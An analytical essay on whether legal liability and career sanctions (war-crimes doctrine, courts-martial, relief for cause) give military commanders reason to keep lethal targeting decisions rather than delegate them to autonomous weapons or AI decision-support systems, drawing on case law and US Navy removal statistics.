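# Command responsibility and career accountability as motives for commanders to retain control of lethal decisions

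## How a commander's own career could affect the choice to delegate

Armed forces hold the officer in command of a ship, a battalion or a squadron personally answerable for what that unit does. If the unit bombs the wrong building, its commander may face a criminal trial, punishment without trial, or the loss of the command and any hope of promotion, even if someone else picked the target. Militaries are now acquiring weapons that attack targets without further human action and software that proposes targets, so these officers have to decide how much of a lethal decision to leave to a machine. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reported on its timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

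One argument about how commanders will choose starts from self-interest:

1. A commander answers for what the unit does, machines included.
2. Answering for a decision means explaining it to a superior, an investigator or a court.
3. Nobody can properly explain a choice that came out of a system they do not understand.
4. So an officer who expects to have to explain will keep the decision, even when handing it over would be faster.

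Official rules give Step 1 solid support. *The Commanding Officer* (2002), the part of U.S. Navy regulations that deals with captains, makes a captain's responsibility "absolute", even when the captain delegates the execution of details. A captain may take on a pilot, a human counterpart of the targeting computer, who typically knows the local waters far better than the crew does. The pilot is "merely an adviser", and the captain still answers for the handling of the ship. In the Panama Canal, however, the pilot takes control of the ship's movement, so the rule allows exceptions, at least where a higher authority has ordered the transfer of control.

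Steps 2 and 3 find their clearest defender in Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. A commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable, Filler argues, has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it, and trusting an algorithm without questioning it is no better than ordering fire on an unverified report. (Filler also concedes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that a machine's logs may leave a better record than a frightened officer's memory. Step 3 is less obvious than it looks.)

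But Filler describes what commanders *ought* to do, whereas step 4 is a prediction about what they will do. Filler also worries that leaders will use machine output as a "moral car wash" or a "synthetic scapegoat" and feel that the system authorised the killing, which counts against the prediction. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School, goes further in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*. He argues that as systems become more sophisticated they become less predictable, and that commanders then feel *less* responsible for what the systems do. On that view, opacity makes commanders more willing to delegate. Asaro made this claim at a conference on the ethics of AI, and the institute's article gives no data for it, so, like step 4, it is plausible but needs testing.

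### What counts as delegating

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition closely follows the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international talks on these weapons have produced no agreed definition, and that the American categories rest mainly on the human's role in selecting and engaging targets. A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets, while a person formally decides.

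CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones should count as an autonomous weapon in its own right once it can do this without an operator. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days.

The formal category may matter less to an officer's career than what the officer does at the screen. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who receives a strike recommendation from a partner country's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. An intelligence cell the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the supporting picture. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, gets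 an answer, authorises the strike, and thinks about it for six months afterwards.

A commander who approves an AI recommendation has made the decision on paper, but may not have *retained control* of it. The Cove article's proposed question for the legal officer is a good test: is the target lawful on the verification we hold, "independent of the AI"? If the answer is yes, the commander has used advice, but if nobody can say, approving the recommendation amounts to delegation. "Delegation" here covers that case as well as the release of an autonomous weapon. Press reports held that Israeli officers in Gaza approved targets from a system named Lavender after about twenty seconds' thought; the Israeli military rejects the reports and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, use the Israeli systems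 as their case study and see a dangerous accountability "chasm" opening around decision support, even with no fully autonomous weapon involved.

Commanders can also exercise control before a weapon is activated. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement and stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation. A commander who sets the area, hours and permitted target types for an autonomous weapon keeps part of the decision and delegates the rest, so "retain or delegate" is a simplification, though still a usable one.

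### Four sanctions, with different proof

The term "exposure" in the argument covers, without distinguishing them, at least four kinds of sanction that an officer can face. The people who impose these sanctions need to establish very different things. The details below are American, mostly naval, because the US Navy publishes its rules; other forces have different rules.

International and national courts can try an officer for war crimes. The prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and part of what it has to prove is a state of mind. War crimes generally require "willful" action, as Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, sets out, which means that the accused intended the violation or acted recklessly. Command responsibility, the doctrine that reaches superiors who knew or should have known of their subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, offers prosecutors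 another way in, with its own difficulties when the "subordinate" is a machine. (Officers often use the same phrase loosely, for a captain's general answerability. Here it means only the criminal doctrine.)

A court-martial is a criminal trial under military law. A senior officer called the convening authority usually sends the case to trial, and the standard of proof is again beyond reasonable doubt. Instead of a war crime, the charge can be a purely military offence such as dereliction of duty, for which negligence may be enough. A court-martial can sentence an officer to confinement, loss of pay and dismissal from the service.

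Administrative discipline is a convenient label for the measures a superior can take against an officer without a trial or removal from post. The most severe is nonjudicial punishment, which naval lawyers class as disciplinary and intend for minor offences. According to the *QUICKMAN June 2025 Update* (2025), a legal handbook for US naval commanders, the officer who imposes it must find only that the accused more likely than not committed the offence. Most rules of evidence do not apply, and the accused has no right to have a lawyer present. The accused can usually refuse the proceeding and risk a court-martial, though not aboard an operational vessel. Milder measures, such as a bad fitness report or a withheld recommendation for promotion, do not count as punishment.

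Relief for cause, the early removal of an officer from command, requires the least justification. Under the U.S. Navy's *Officer Detachment for Cause* (2007), a superior who wants to remove an ordinary officer over a single failure must show gross negligence or complete disregard of duty. Failing an inspection is not enough if the engineering officer prepared for it. The standard for removing an officer *in command* is much lower. The immediate superior needs only an "articulated, fact-supported" loss of confidence and the concurrence of an admiral in the chain of command. The superior can remove the officer at once and send the paperwork afterwards, and the officer can then respond in writing, usually within 15 days. If the personnel command approves the request, it goes into the officer's permanent record and damages the chances of promotion, good assignments and places at service schools.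 Similarly, under the U.S. Army's *Relief for Cause*, misconduct, poor judgment or inability to do the job can each justify a senior commander's loss of confidence.

Because of these differences, the same fact can help an officer before one authority and hurt the officer before another. If a commander truthfully says, "I did not know why the system chose that building," this may be close to a defence in a war-crimes trial. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) traces accountability gaps to the difficulty of attributing criminal responsibility to people who had little or no control over the weapon. Crootof concludes that where no human acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody can or should be criminally liable. Philosophers call the broader worry the responsibility gap. A preprint by Schieman recounts Robert Sparrow's claim that neither the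 engineers, nor the commanders, nor the machine could justly answer for such a crime. An admiral deciding whether to keep that commander in post does not face this difficulty, because not knowing why the system chose the building is itself a reason to doubt the commander's judgment.

If fear for their careers discourages commanders from delegating lethal decisions, the risk of being relieved of command or denied promotion probably deters them more than the prospect of a war-crimes trial. This inference is based on the rules and does not yet account for how often superiors use them.

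### A simple model of the choice

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. The model here is an illustration made for this discussion, with invented figures.

Expected personal cost = e·b·S + m·c·T

The first product is the officer's expected sanction for a wrongful strike, where *e* is the chance that such a strike happens, *b* is the chance that the officer is sanctioned for it, and *S* is the sanction's severity. The second is the expected sanction for being too slow, where *m* is the chance that the mission fails through slowness, *c* is the chance that the officer is sanctioned for that failure, and *T* is the sanction's severity. Here S = T = 1, so the two sanctions are equally severe.

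Suppose a commander who retains control has a 2% chance of a wrongful strike, a 30% chance of a sanction if one happens, and a 5% chance of failing by acting too slowly. Delegating leaves the chance of a wrongful strike at 2% but raises the chance of a sanction for one to 50%, because the commander cannot explain the decision. It also cuts the chance of failing by acting too slowly to 1%. If superiors punish slowness 10% of the time, the combined risk of punishment is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.011 for retaining control and 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.011 for delegating, so the commander has no selfish reason to prefer either.

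Small changes tip the balance:

| Assumption | Cost of retaining | Cost of delegating | Cheaper for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness punished 10% of the time | 0.011 | 0.011 | Neither |
| Slowness never punished | 0.006 | 0.010 | Retaining |
| Slowness punished 30% of the time | 0.021 | 0.013 | Delegating |
| Slowness punished 10% of the time; sanction after a delegated wrongful strike falls to 20% | 0.011 | 0.005 | Delegating |

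The last row is blame shifting, a fall in the blame or punishment a person receives because a machine took part in the decision. It does something the other rows do not. With equal severities and equal error rates, retaining control is cheaper only if

e × (b delegating − b retaining) > c × (m retaining − m delegating).

With the original numbers, the left side is 0.004 and the right side is 0.04 × c, so the two options break even at c = 10%. If a machine's involvement makes a sanction *less* likely, the left side turns negative. As long as delegating is also faster, a self-interested officer then delegates at any value of c, even in a service that never punishes slowness (c = 0).

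Two of the simplifications are questionable. The first is that the sanctions are equally severe, since a wrongful strike might end in prison and slowness in a dull posting. Doubling S brings retaining to 0.017 and delegating to 0.021, so retaining control is again better for the officer. Strictly, b·S should be a sum over the four sanctions, and delegation could lower the criminal part while raising the career part. The second simplification is that the human and the machine have equal error rates. If the machine halved the chance of a wrongful strike, then at the original S delegating would come to 0.006 and retaining to 0.011, and delegating would be in the interest of both the officer and the civilians nearby. Filler makes a moral version of this point, arguing that a commander who prefers a familiar but less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety.

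### What evidence could settle it

Replacing the model's invented values with real ones would answer the question about incentives. The answer depends on how likely sanctions are, whether delegation raises or lowers that likelihood, whether superiors also punish slowness, and whether officers act on any of this.

Legal doctrine can establish what a court *could* convict an officer of, but not how often officers are sanctioned. Personnel records can show how often officers lose their commands and why, but a count of fired captains has little bearing on lethal decisions if most were fired for something else. Disciplinary outcomes after mistaken strikes are more relevant because they show what happened to the people involved in a specific harm. However, there are few of these cases, and governments keep many of the details secret.

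The effect of delegation on blame is harder to study. Investigations of past errors by automated air defences involve real deaths and careers, and can reveal whether blame fell on the machine, the commander or a junior operator who had little control. But the cases are few and the systems are older than today's AI. Official rules on testing and legal review show what paperwork a commander could point to afterwards. In mock-jury studies and blame experiments, researchers can change only the machine's role in the story, which no investigation can do. However, the people judging are usually not the admirals and generals who can end a commander's career.

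Wartime history is the natural place to look for commanders who were punished for caution, because superiors in peacetime have few occasions to remove anyone for attacking too slowly. It can show that such removals happen, but estimating *c* would also require knowing how many cautious officers kept their jobs.

Even perfect figures for all of this would describe only the incentive, not how officers respond to it. Officers may misjudge the odds, or may care more about their troops, the mission and the people a strike could harm than about promotion. Behavioural experiments can record what people choose when a machine might share the blame, but the stakes are small. Researchers can also survey officers, but the officers' answers may not match what they would do with ninety seconds to decide.

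## What the law of war holds a commander answerable for

A war crime is the gravest charge a commander can face after an unlawful strike. A prosecutor can charge the commander with committing the crime, by ordering the attack or activating the weapon, or, under command responsibility, with failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Writers on autonomous weapons often turn to command responsibility because it doesn't require proof that the commander meant anyone to die. But judges developed it for people who command soldiers, and it applies poorly to machines.

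### From Yamashita to Article 28

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops murdered civilians and prisoners in enormous numbers while American forces were breaking up his army and its communications. In October 1945 the US Army brought him before a military commission, charged with failing to control his troops and "permitting them to commit" atrocities, rather than with committing or ordering them himself. The commission sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, and he was hanged the following February.

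In between, his lawyers went to the US Supreme Court. The judges asked whether the law of war obliges an army commander to do what he can to keep his troops from committing such crimes (the passage is reprinted in *United States, In re Yamashita*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, which looks after the treaties on the conduct of war). The majority answered yes but did not settle what the commander has to know. "We do not here appraise the evidence," the majority wrote (quoted in Citizendium's *In re Yamashita*). A dissenting judge pointed out, in an opinion reproduced by PHDN, that the majority never expressly required knowledge for guilt. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the Americans hanged a general for crimes he did not know about.

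Twenty-five years later, an American military judge applied a much narrower standard to an American officer, Captain Ernest Medina, whose company killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, in March 1968. At Medina's court-martial in 1971, the judge told the panel that a commander is responsible if he actually knows that his troops are committing a war crime, or are about to, and wrongfully fails to act, and that being at the scene was not enough. The Army's 1956 field manual also held commanders responsible if they should have known, from reports or by other means, but the judge left that out of his instruction. Medina said he had learned of the massacre too late to stop it, and the panel acquitted him after about an hour.

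The states that drafted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 chose a standard between these two. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent their subordinates' breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Under Article 86, superiors are liable if they knew of a breach or had information from which they should have concluded that one was happening or about to happen. The ICRC's *Article 86* (1977) provides for "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be", so the drafters expected some of these failures to lead to discipline rather than a trial. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* treats the core rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they ratified the treaty.

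The tribunal that the UN Security Council set up for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 worked with three elements, and Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds them in every modern version of the doctrine:

- a relationship of superior and subordinate;
- the superior's actual or presumed knowledge of the subordinate's crime;
- the superior's failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

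The tribunal's statute set the knowledge requirement as "had reason to know", and its judges required that some information had been available to put the commander on notice. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), uses "should have known" for military commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, read this as a negligence standard that requires commanders to find out what their forces are doing, whether or not anyone has told them.

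If a commander never asked what the troops were doing and so never heard about their crimes, the judge in Medina's court-martial would have told the panel to acquit. The Yugoslavia tribunal would probably have had to acquit too, unless a report of the crimes had been lying unread on the commander's desk. An ICC prosecutor could argue, even without such a report, that the commander should have asked.

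Even under the ICC's standard, convictions are hard to obtain and to keep. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician with his own militia, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president, and they murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 the ICC sentenced him to 18 years in its first conviction under Article 28. The appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two in June 2018. The majority held, among other things, that the trial judges had not allowed enough for the difficulty of policing troops in another country, and that a commander need not take every measure that looks possible in hindsight. As Buchan and Tsagourias read the ruling, shortcomings in the measures count against a commander only if they were serious and the commander knew of them and had both the practical ability and the authority to correct them. An officer whose drones are out of radio contact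 could use much of this reasoning as a defence.

Bemba had spent ten years in custody by then, so a prosecution can ruin a defendant's life even when it fails.

### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias make the most detailed attempt to apply these elements to a machine. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, but nearly all of their argument also applies to drones. They treat the weapon as a subordinate because, like a soldier, it makes its own choices within a system of command and control.

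A prosecutor must first prove that the commander had "effective control", the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The trial judges in Bemba's case listed ten signs of it, including the power to give orders, to send forces into battle and withdraw them, and to discipline them. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of these apply to a weapon that a commander can instruct, restrict, monitor and switch off. They concede that control weakens as the weapon gets faster or moves out of contact. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so the people who released the worm could not communicate with it once it was inside.

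A court can infer that a commander knew a civilian network would be attacked if the weapon lists it as a target beforehand, but not if the list is unintelligible or arrives nanoseconds before the attack. Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept technical ignorance as an excuse, and they would fault a commander for not installing a more accurate version of the software when one was available. But a commander has to know only what a reasonable commander would have known, and they accept that nobody can foresee everything a learning system will do in a new environment.

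The duty to punish looks absurd when the offender is software. Buchan and Tsagourias address this by relying on the word "repress" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The Bemba trial judges defined it with verbs such as "restrain" and "subdue", so Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander can repress a faulty weapon by having programmers patch it or by withdrawing it from the field.

The main difficulty in applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons is that a commander answers for crimes that subordinates commit, a war crime requires a guilty mind, and a machine does not have one. Buchan and Tsagourias first suggest that a machine can be "aware" in the sense the Rome Statute requires, because it senses circumstances and its code registers consequences. They prefer a second answer, that the doctrine requires only a wrongful act from the subordinate. If a mentally impaired soldier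 kills civilians, they argue, the soldier may have an excuse, but the commander who let it happen does not. The commander should likewise have no excuse when the killing is done by a weapon that cannot form an intention.

Spadaro rejects these arguments for treating autonomous weapons as subordinates. Armies replace, withdraw and restrict all their weapons, she points out, and that does not make the weapons subordinates. Effective control means being able to do things like discipline subordinates or hand them over for prosecution. A commander can never do these things to a machine, and so does not have effective control over it. An impaired soldier may be excused for lacking intent, but this is an exception among humans, whereas a machine always lacks intent. She also mentions a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated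 drone. Soldiers may well come to think of these systems as colleagues, but that does not change the systems' legal status.

Spadaro's seems the better reading of the current law. Article 28 makes commanders responsible *for* their forces' crimes, so a prosecutor has to show that there was a crime. The ICC can try only natural persons, and the governments discussing these weapons at the UN have agreed that nobody should anthropomorphise them. Buchan and Tsagourias do have a point about the doctrine's purpose. In its *Halilović* judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal treated command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, and on that view an officer who ignores a known software fault looks much like one who ignores a murderous sergeant.

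The doctrine still applies as usual when a human subordinate uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime. But Spadaro points out that if the weapon's autonomy kept the operator from having the required intent, the operator committed no war crime, so the operator's superior cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. An opaque system can therefore protect everyone in the chain of command from liability. She thinks this protection is likely to work only for the first malfunction. After that, both operator and superior are on notice, and the superior may have to take the system out of use until it is fixed.

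### The officer who activates the weapon

A prosecutor who charges the commander directly does not need to show that a subordinate was involved. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examines the possible cases in a study of responsibility for autonomous weapons. An officer who deliberately sets the weapon on civilians, or is virtually certain that it will attack them, clearly has the necessary intent under either treaty. It is disputed whether an officer who only took a risk does.

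Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must be "wilful". According to the ICRC's commentary and the Yugoslavia tribunal, this includes recklessness, meaning that the person accepts that the result is possible without being certain of it. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Rome Statute uses the word "intentionally", and its general rule requires awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the ICC's appeals judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. Many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough at the ICC, though some argue that the court could accept *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law form of intent in which the person foresees a harmful result and is reconciled to it. An officer who foresaw that an attack might be indiscriminate and launched it anyway might therefore be guilty under the protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

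If recklessness is not enough for a war crime, most of the realistic cases involving autonomous weapons fall outside the law of war crimes, because hardly any commander will want such a weapon to kill civilians and few will be certain that it is about to. But a loose standard of recklessness could turn lawful attacks into crimes whenever they went badly, because every commander who attacks near civilians accepts some risk to them, and the law permits that within limits.

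The protocol makes prosecution harder in a different respect, because it requires proof that the attack killed or injured civilians, whereas under the Rome Statute it is enough that the attack was directed at them. SIPRI notes that the causal link may be difficult to prove when nobody can reconstruct why the weapon did what it did.

Neither treaty makes negligence a war crime, although some states punish it under their own laws. Failing to verify a target violates the law of war, but it isn't a crime in itself and is at most evidence of intent. Even negligence may be hard to prove, according to SIPRI, because automation bias and confusing interfaces can keep users from noticing the risk. It is also unsettled whether an officer who does not press the abort button commits a war crime. The Rome Statute's negotiators considered a general rule on omissions but could not agree on one.

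### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that responsibility requires control, and that nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007 and gave separate reasons for not holding the programmers, the commander or the machine responsible. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander's orders did not determine which target it chose. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it is meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

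Human Rights Watch made the argument in legal terms in *Mind the Gap* (2015), adding that victims would struggle to win compensation in civil courts because governments and their contractors often have immunity. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) attributes the problem to speed, writing that a guilty mind may be impossible to prove once a weapon operates too fast for people to supervise it effectively.

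Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks the gap is overstated. An example in Miller's *Command Responsibility* supports him. A commander orders a strike with a satellite-guided bomb, the guidance fails, and the bomb hits a civilian building. The commander had good reason to trust the bomb, so there is probably no violation, let alone a crime. Any technology can fail like this. If the gap consists of accidents for which no one is to blame, it already existed with older weapons such as artillery. But this argument holds only if failures of autonomous weapons are also rare and unrelated to anyone's choices. A failure can result from a commander's choice to send a system into surroundings it was never tested in.

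Filler starts from that choice. He argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent decisions by institutions, not from the technology, and that those who authorise a system they cannot reliably understand are culpable for doing so. Buchan and Tsagourias say something similar about what a reasonable commander would refuse to deploy. The moral argument is hard to fault, but it is a weak basis for conviction because the wrong Filler describes is mainly a failure of precaution, which is not a war crime. Such blame would more naturally lead to a reprimand or a relief for cause.

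Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses command responsibility to define "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats have used for years without agreeing on its meaning. He argues that commanders, who have never controlled every pull of a trigger, need only enough control to do their duty. They must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. A commander who fails to investigate and keeps using the weapon could be criminally liable for what it does next.

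Of all these positions, Miller's comes closest to the argument that commanders will keep control of decisions they could not explain if a machine made them. He writes that if investigators cannot find out why an AI did something unforeseen, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon sharply or stop using it. The legal threat to commanders is weaker than he suggests, though, if Spadaro is right that a machine's error is not a subordinate's crime.

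In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff propose changing the doctrine because they believe commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard when AI systems carry out tasks across a mission. They would instead ask whether the commander acted reasonably by the standards of properly trained peers, and they would make acquisition officials criminally liable if an approved weapon's violations were foreseeable. Buchan and Tsagourias would presumably reply that the present standard already holds commanders only to what a reasonable commander would know. The proposal would also weaken the motive to retain control. A commander who used an approved weapon as trained would have less to fear from delegating, because liability would have shifted to the officials who acquired it.

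These writers disagree about whether the gap is a scandal, an ordinary accident or somebody's fault, but few think a court could convict a commander of a war crime for the first occurrence of a failure that no one could have foreseen.

### A weapon that is wrong 5% of the time

Many failures will not be unforeseeable, because testers will have measured how often they happen. Suppose a commander activates a drone that hunts tanks along a road, a variation on an example of Miller's. Tests have shown that it attacks 5% of the civilian vehicles it encounters, and the commander knows this. It fires on a minibus and kills six people. (All the figures are invented.)

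The danger to civilians from the 5% error rate depends on how busy the road is. If two civilian vehicles pass while the drone is active, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If a hundred pass, the chance is above 99%, and the commander should expect about five wrongful attacks. These probabilities assume that the errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, since a system that mistakes one minibus for a tank will probably mistake the next one too.

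| Route | What the prosecutor must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on civilians, Rome Statute | The commander meant the drone to attack civilians, or was virtually certain that it would | A 10% risk is far from certainty; on the busy road, the defence replies that the attack was aimed at tanks |
| Attack on civilians, Protocol I | The commander foresaw and accepted the risk of an attack on civilians, and the attack killed or injured them | Whether recklessness is enough; whether the risk was justified |
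| Disproportionate attack, either treaty | The commander knew that civilian losses would be excessive ("clearly" so at the ICC) for the expected military advantage | Actual deaths do not settle what the commander expected; a misidentified target may not count as incidental harm |
| Command responsibility for the drone | The drone was a subordinate under effective control and committed a "crime" that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or repress | A machine has no criminal intent |
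| Command responsibility for a human operator | As above, but for a person's crime, with that person's intent | Here the commander activated the drone, so there is no such person |
| Negligence under national law | The commander did not take the care that a reasonably careful officer would have taken | Not a war crime under either treaty; national laws differ |

On the quiet road, the commander is probably safe from a war-crimes conviction. Limiting when and where the weapon operates is the kind of precaution Miller asks for, and the drone might have been the more careful choice if a human crew would have made more mistakes. On the busy road, the prosecutor has a real case, because the test report gave the error's frequency and the commander cannot call it unforeseeable. Recklessness would be fairly easy to argue. Virtual certainty is arguable too, though a court would have to decide whether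 knowing that *some* civilian vehicle will be hit is the same as directing an attack at civilians. It also matters whether the weapons review had cleared the drone for roads like this one, since SIPRI suggests that use outside the approved conditions could help to prove intent or knowledge.

If the commander had never opened the test report, every direct war-crimes charge in the table would be harder to prove, because each depends on what the commander actually foresaw. The "should have known" standard would cover a commander who avoided reading the report, but it applies only to the crimes of subordinates. An officer who delegates without asking questions may therefore be safer from war-crimes charges than one who reads the report.

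### The Australian medals

In November 2020 an inquiry led by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. He found no evidence that officers at troop level or above had known of the killings or been recklessly indifferent to them. That left prosecutors with little to use against those officers, because Australia's criminal code requires knowledge or recklessness, while the Rome Statute also covers commanders who "should have known" of the crimes.

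Brereton nonetheless held that these commanders bore "moral command responsibility" for what happened under their command, whether or not they were personally at fault. In September 2024 the defence minister, Richard Marles, announced that some officers who had commanded during the period would lose their medals for service in Afghanistan. The government did not name the officers or say how many there were, and no court had convicted any of them.

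The commanders lost their decorations even though their ignorance would have been close to a complete defence at a trial. An officer whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong people could likewise face action from a minister even if the prosecutor has no case. However, this is only one episode, and it followed a scandal about dozens of alleged murders. Nearly four years passed between the report and the announcement, and the officers lost honours but not their commands. A single wrongful strike by a machine might not provoke a similar response.

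The treaties and judgments show what charges a prosecutor could bring against a commander and how the commander could answer them, but not how often anyone enforces the law.

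## Personnel records: how often US Navy captains lose command, and why

Courts rarely try commanders for war crimes, but the US Navy fires a commanding officer about once a month. Inspectors, officers and reporters have tried to count these removals for more than twenty years, so the Navy offers unusually good evidence on career accountability. The evidence on lethal decisions is much weaker, because many of the officers counted lost their commands over drink, sex or bullying, and the inspectors who sorted the cases had no category for wrongful use of force.

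### What "loss of confidence" covers

The Naval Inspector General's *Commanding Officer Detach for Cause Study* (2010) lists the four grounds on which the Navy's personnel manual then let superiors remove a commanding officer: misconduct, a serious event caused by gross negligence or complete disregard of duty, poor performance over a long period, and loss of confidence. Loss of confidence requires no proof of a particular offence, so refuting the allegations may not save an officer's command. One officer, 30 months into a command, refuted the individual allegations against him but did not get the command back because his superior's confidence did not return. Another officer took over a unit with old, undiscovered problems and soon lost the job. The inspectors thought this officer had never had a viable chance to succeed.

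The Navy uses the same phrase in public for almost every removal. In *Navy relieves commander of destroyer USS Michael Murphy*, Roza and Slayton (2026) call the phrase a catchall for anything from a shipboard accident to an officer's personal misconduct.

Relief is the removal of an officer from command. Detachment for cause is the formal procedure that may follow. It exists partly for budget reasons, because it waives the normal tour length and releases the money to move the officer to a new post. A superior who can find the officer a job nearby, or who has a successor ready, may not need it. The inspectors also found cases in which personnel managers changed an officer's orders so that the officer left early and quietly, as if the tour had gone well.

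An officer's file can be misleading too. One superior removed a commanding officer over an affair with the ex-wife of someone in the unit, then gave the officer high marks in the next fitness report and praise as a "mentor". A promotion board would still have found the record of a formal detachment elsewhere in the file.

### Four counts of the same year

In 2004, a year after removals doubled, four Navy captains working for the inspector general tried to list every commanding officer removed since January 1999. The Navy had no central list, and most commands kept investigation files for no more than three years, so the team used personnel databases, complaint files, interviews and "corporate memory". The Naval Inspector General's *Report on Commanding Officers Detached for Cause* lists 78 removals up to June 2004, though the early years are probably incomplete. Superiors removed about 12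 officers a year in 2001 and 2002, slightly under 1% of the Navy's 1,291 commands below admiral level, and 26 in 2003. A second team, in 2010, counted another 80 removals between January 2005 and September 2010, again about 1% a year.

Both teams sorted the cases by the main reason for the removal:

| Main reason | Jan 1999 – June 2004 | Jan 2005 – Sept 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal misconduct | 27 (36%) | 43 (54%) |
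| Abusive or unhealthy command climate | 13 (17%) | 11 (14%) |
| Accidents and poor performance | 35 (47%) | 26 (33%) |
| Total with a known reason | 75 | 80 |

The 26 is the remainder after subtracting the other rows. About half of the later misconduct cases involved adultery, inappropriate relationships, harassment or sexual assault. Accidents such as collisions, groundings and crew deaths accounted for 24 of the 35 professional failures in the first period. In the second, they accounted for about two removals a year.

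At 1% a year, an officer on a typical 28-month tour has roughly a 2.3% chance of losing the command. For an officer who could rule out personal misconduct, the chance would be between 1% and 1.5%. These risks are small. Superiors do not remove everyone who gets into trouble; the 2004 team found 21 officers who had stayed in command after someone reported problems, and suspected there were more. The 2004 team found no removal that looked unwarranted, but the teams consisted of Navy officers judging their own service's decisions.

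Sources differ on how many commanding officers the Navy removed in 2010. Light (2012), in *The Navy's Moral Compass*, gives 23 and argues that the Navy has an integrity problem among its commanding officers. The inspectors had counted 15 by the end of that September. Vogt (2015), in *Revisiting the Navy's Moral Compass*, reports 17 from the newspaper *Navy Times* and three from the Navy's personnel command. Much of the variation is probably because some sources count reliefs and others count formal detachments.

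Vogt, a Navy captain, wanted to know whether conduct had improved after June 2011, when the Navy's top officer issued a "Charge of Command" that set out what he expected of commanding officers. The personnel command did not supply its data, so Vogt used the *Navy Times* list. Firings for personal misconduct fell from 13 in 2010 to five in 2013. But firings with no published reason became more common, so the real decline may have been smaller. Vogt thinks many of the unexplained cases could be professional failures, since a sex scandal is more likely to reach the press.

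The Navy did not announce every removal in 2026, so a count based on its announcements would be too low. In February the U.S. Navy (2026) announced that it had removed the captain of the destroyer Mason. In August it removed the captain of the submarine West Virginia (Ceder, 2026, *Navy fires commanding officer of USS West Virginia*) and the head of a medical command (Barrett, 2026, *Navy removes California-based medicine and readiness CO*). On 27 September it removed the captain of the destroyer Michael Murphy, nine months into a deployment that included combat with Iran, but did not announce it. The news came out on 12 November. Roza and Slayton write that in October the Navy also said nothing about removing three leaders of the submarine South Dakota until a Connecticut newspaper reported it.

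### From second chances to none

Captain Michael Junge, who has commanded a ship, studied removals from 1945 to 2015 for his doctorate. In an interview with Nelson, in *Crimes of Command in the U.S. Navy*, he concludes that the Navy now removes more commanders, for more reasons, and has "almost completely ended any sort of recovery" for them. He expected the rise to begin with the Tailhook sexual-assault scandal of 1991, but found that it began in the early 1980s. He thinks a commander is likely to be removed when three things coincide: a poor relationship with superiors, press coverage, and some damage to ships, people or the Navy's image.

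The claim about numbers is weaker. Junge reasons that if a 1% removal rate had been normal when the Navy had a thousand ships or more, people would have heard about it. But he notes in his dissertation, *From Pillar to Pillory* (2018), that the Navy did not announce most removals before 2000. A reviewer in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Book Review* (2019) also notes that his records were sparse.

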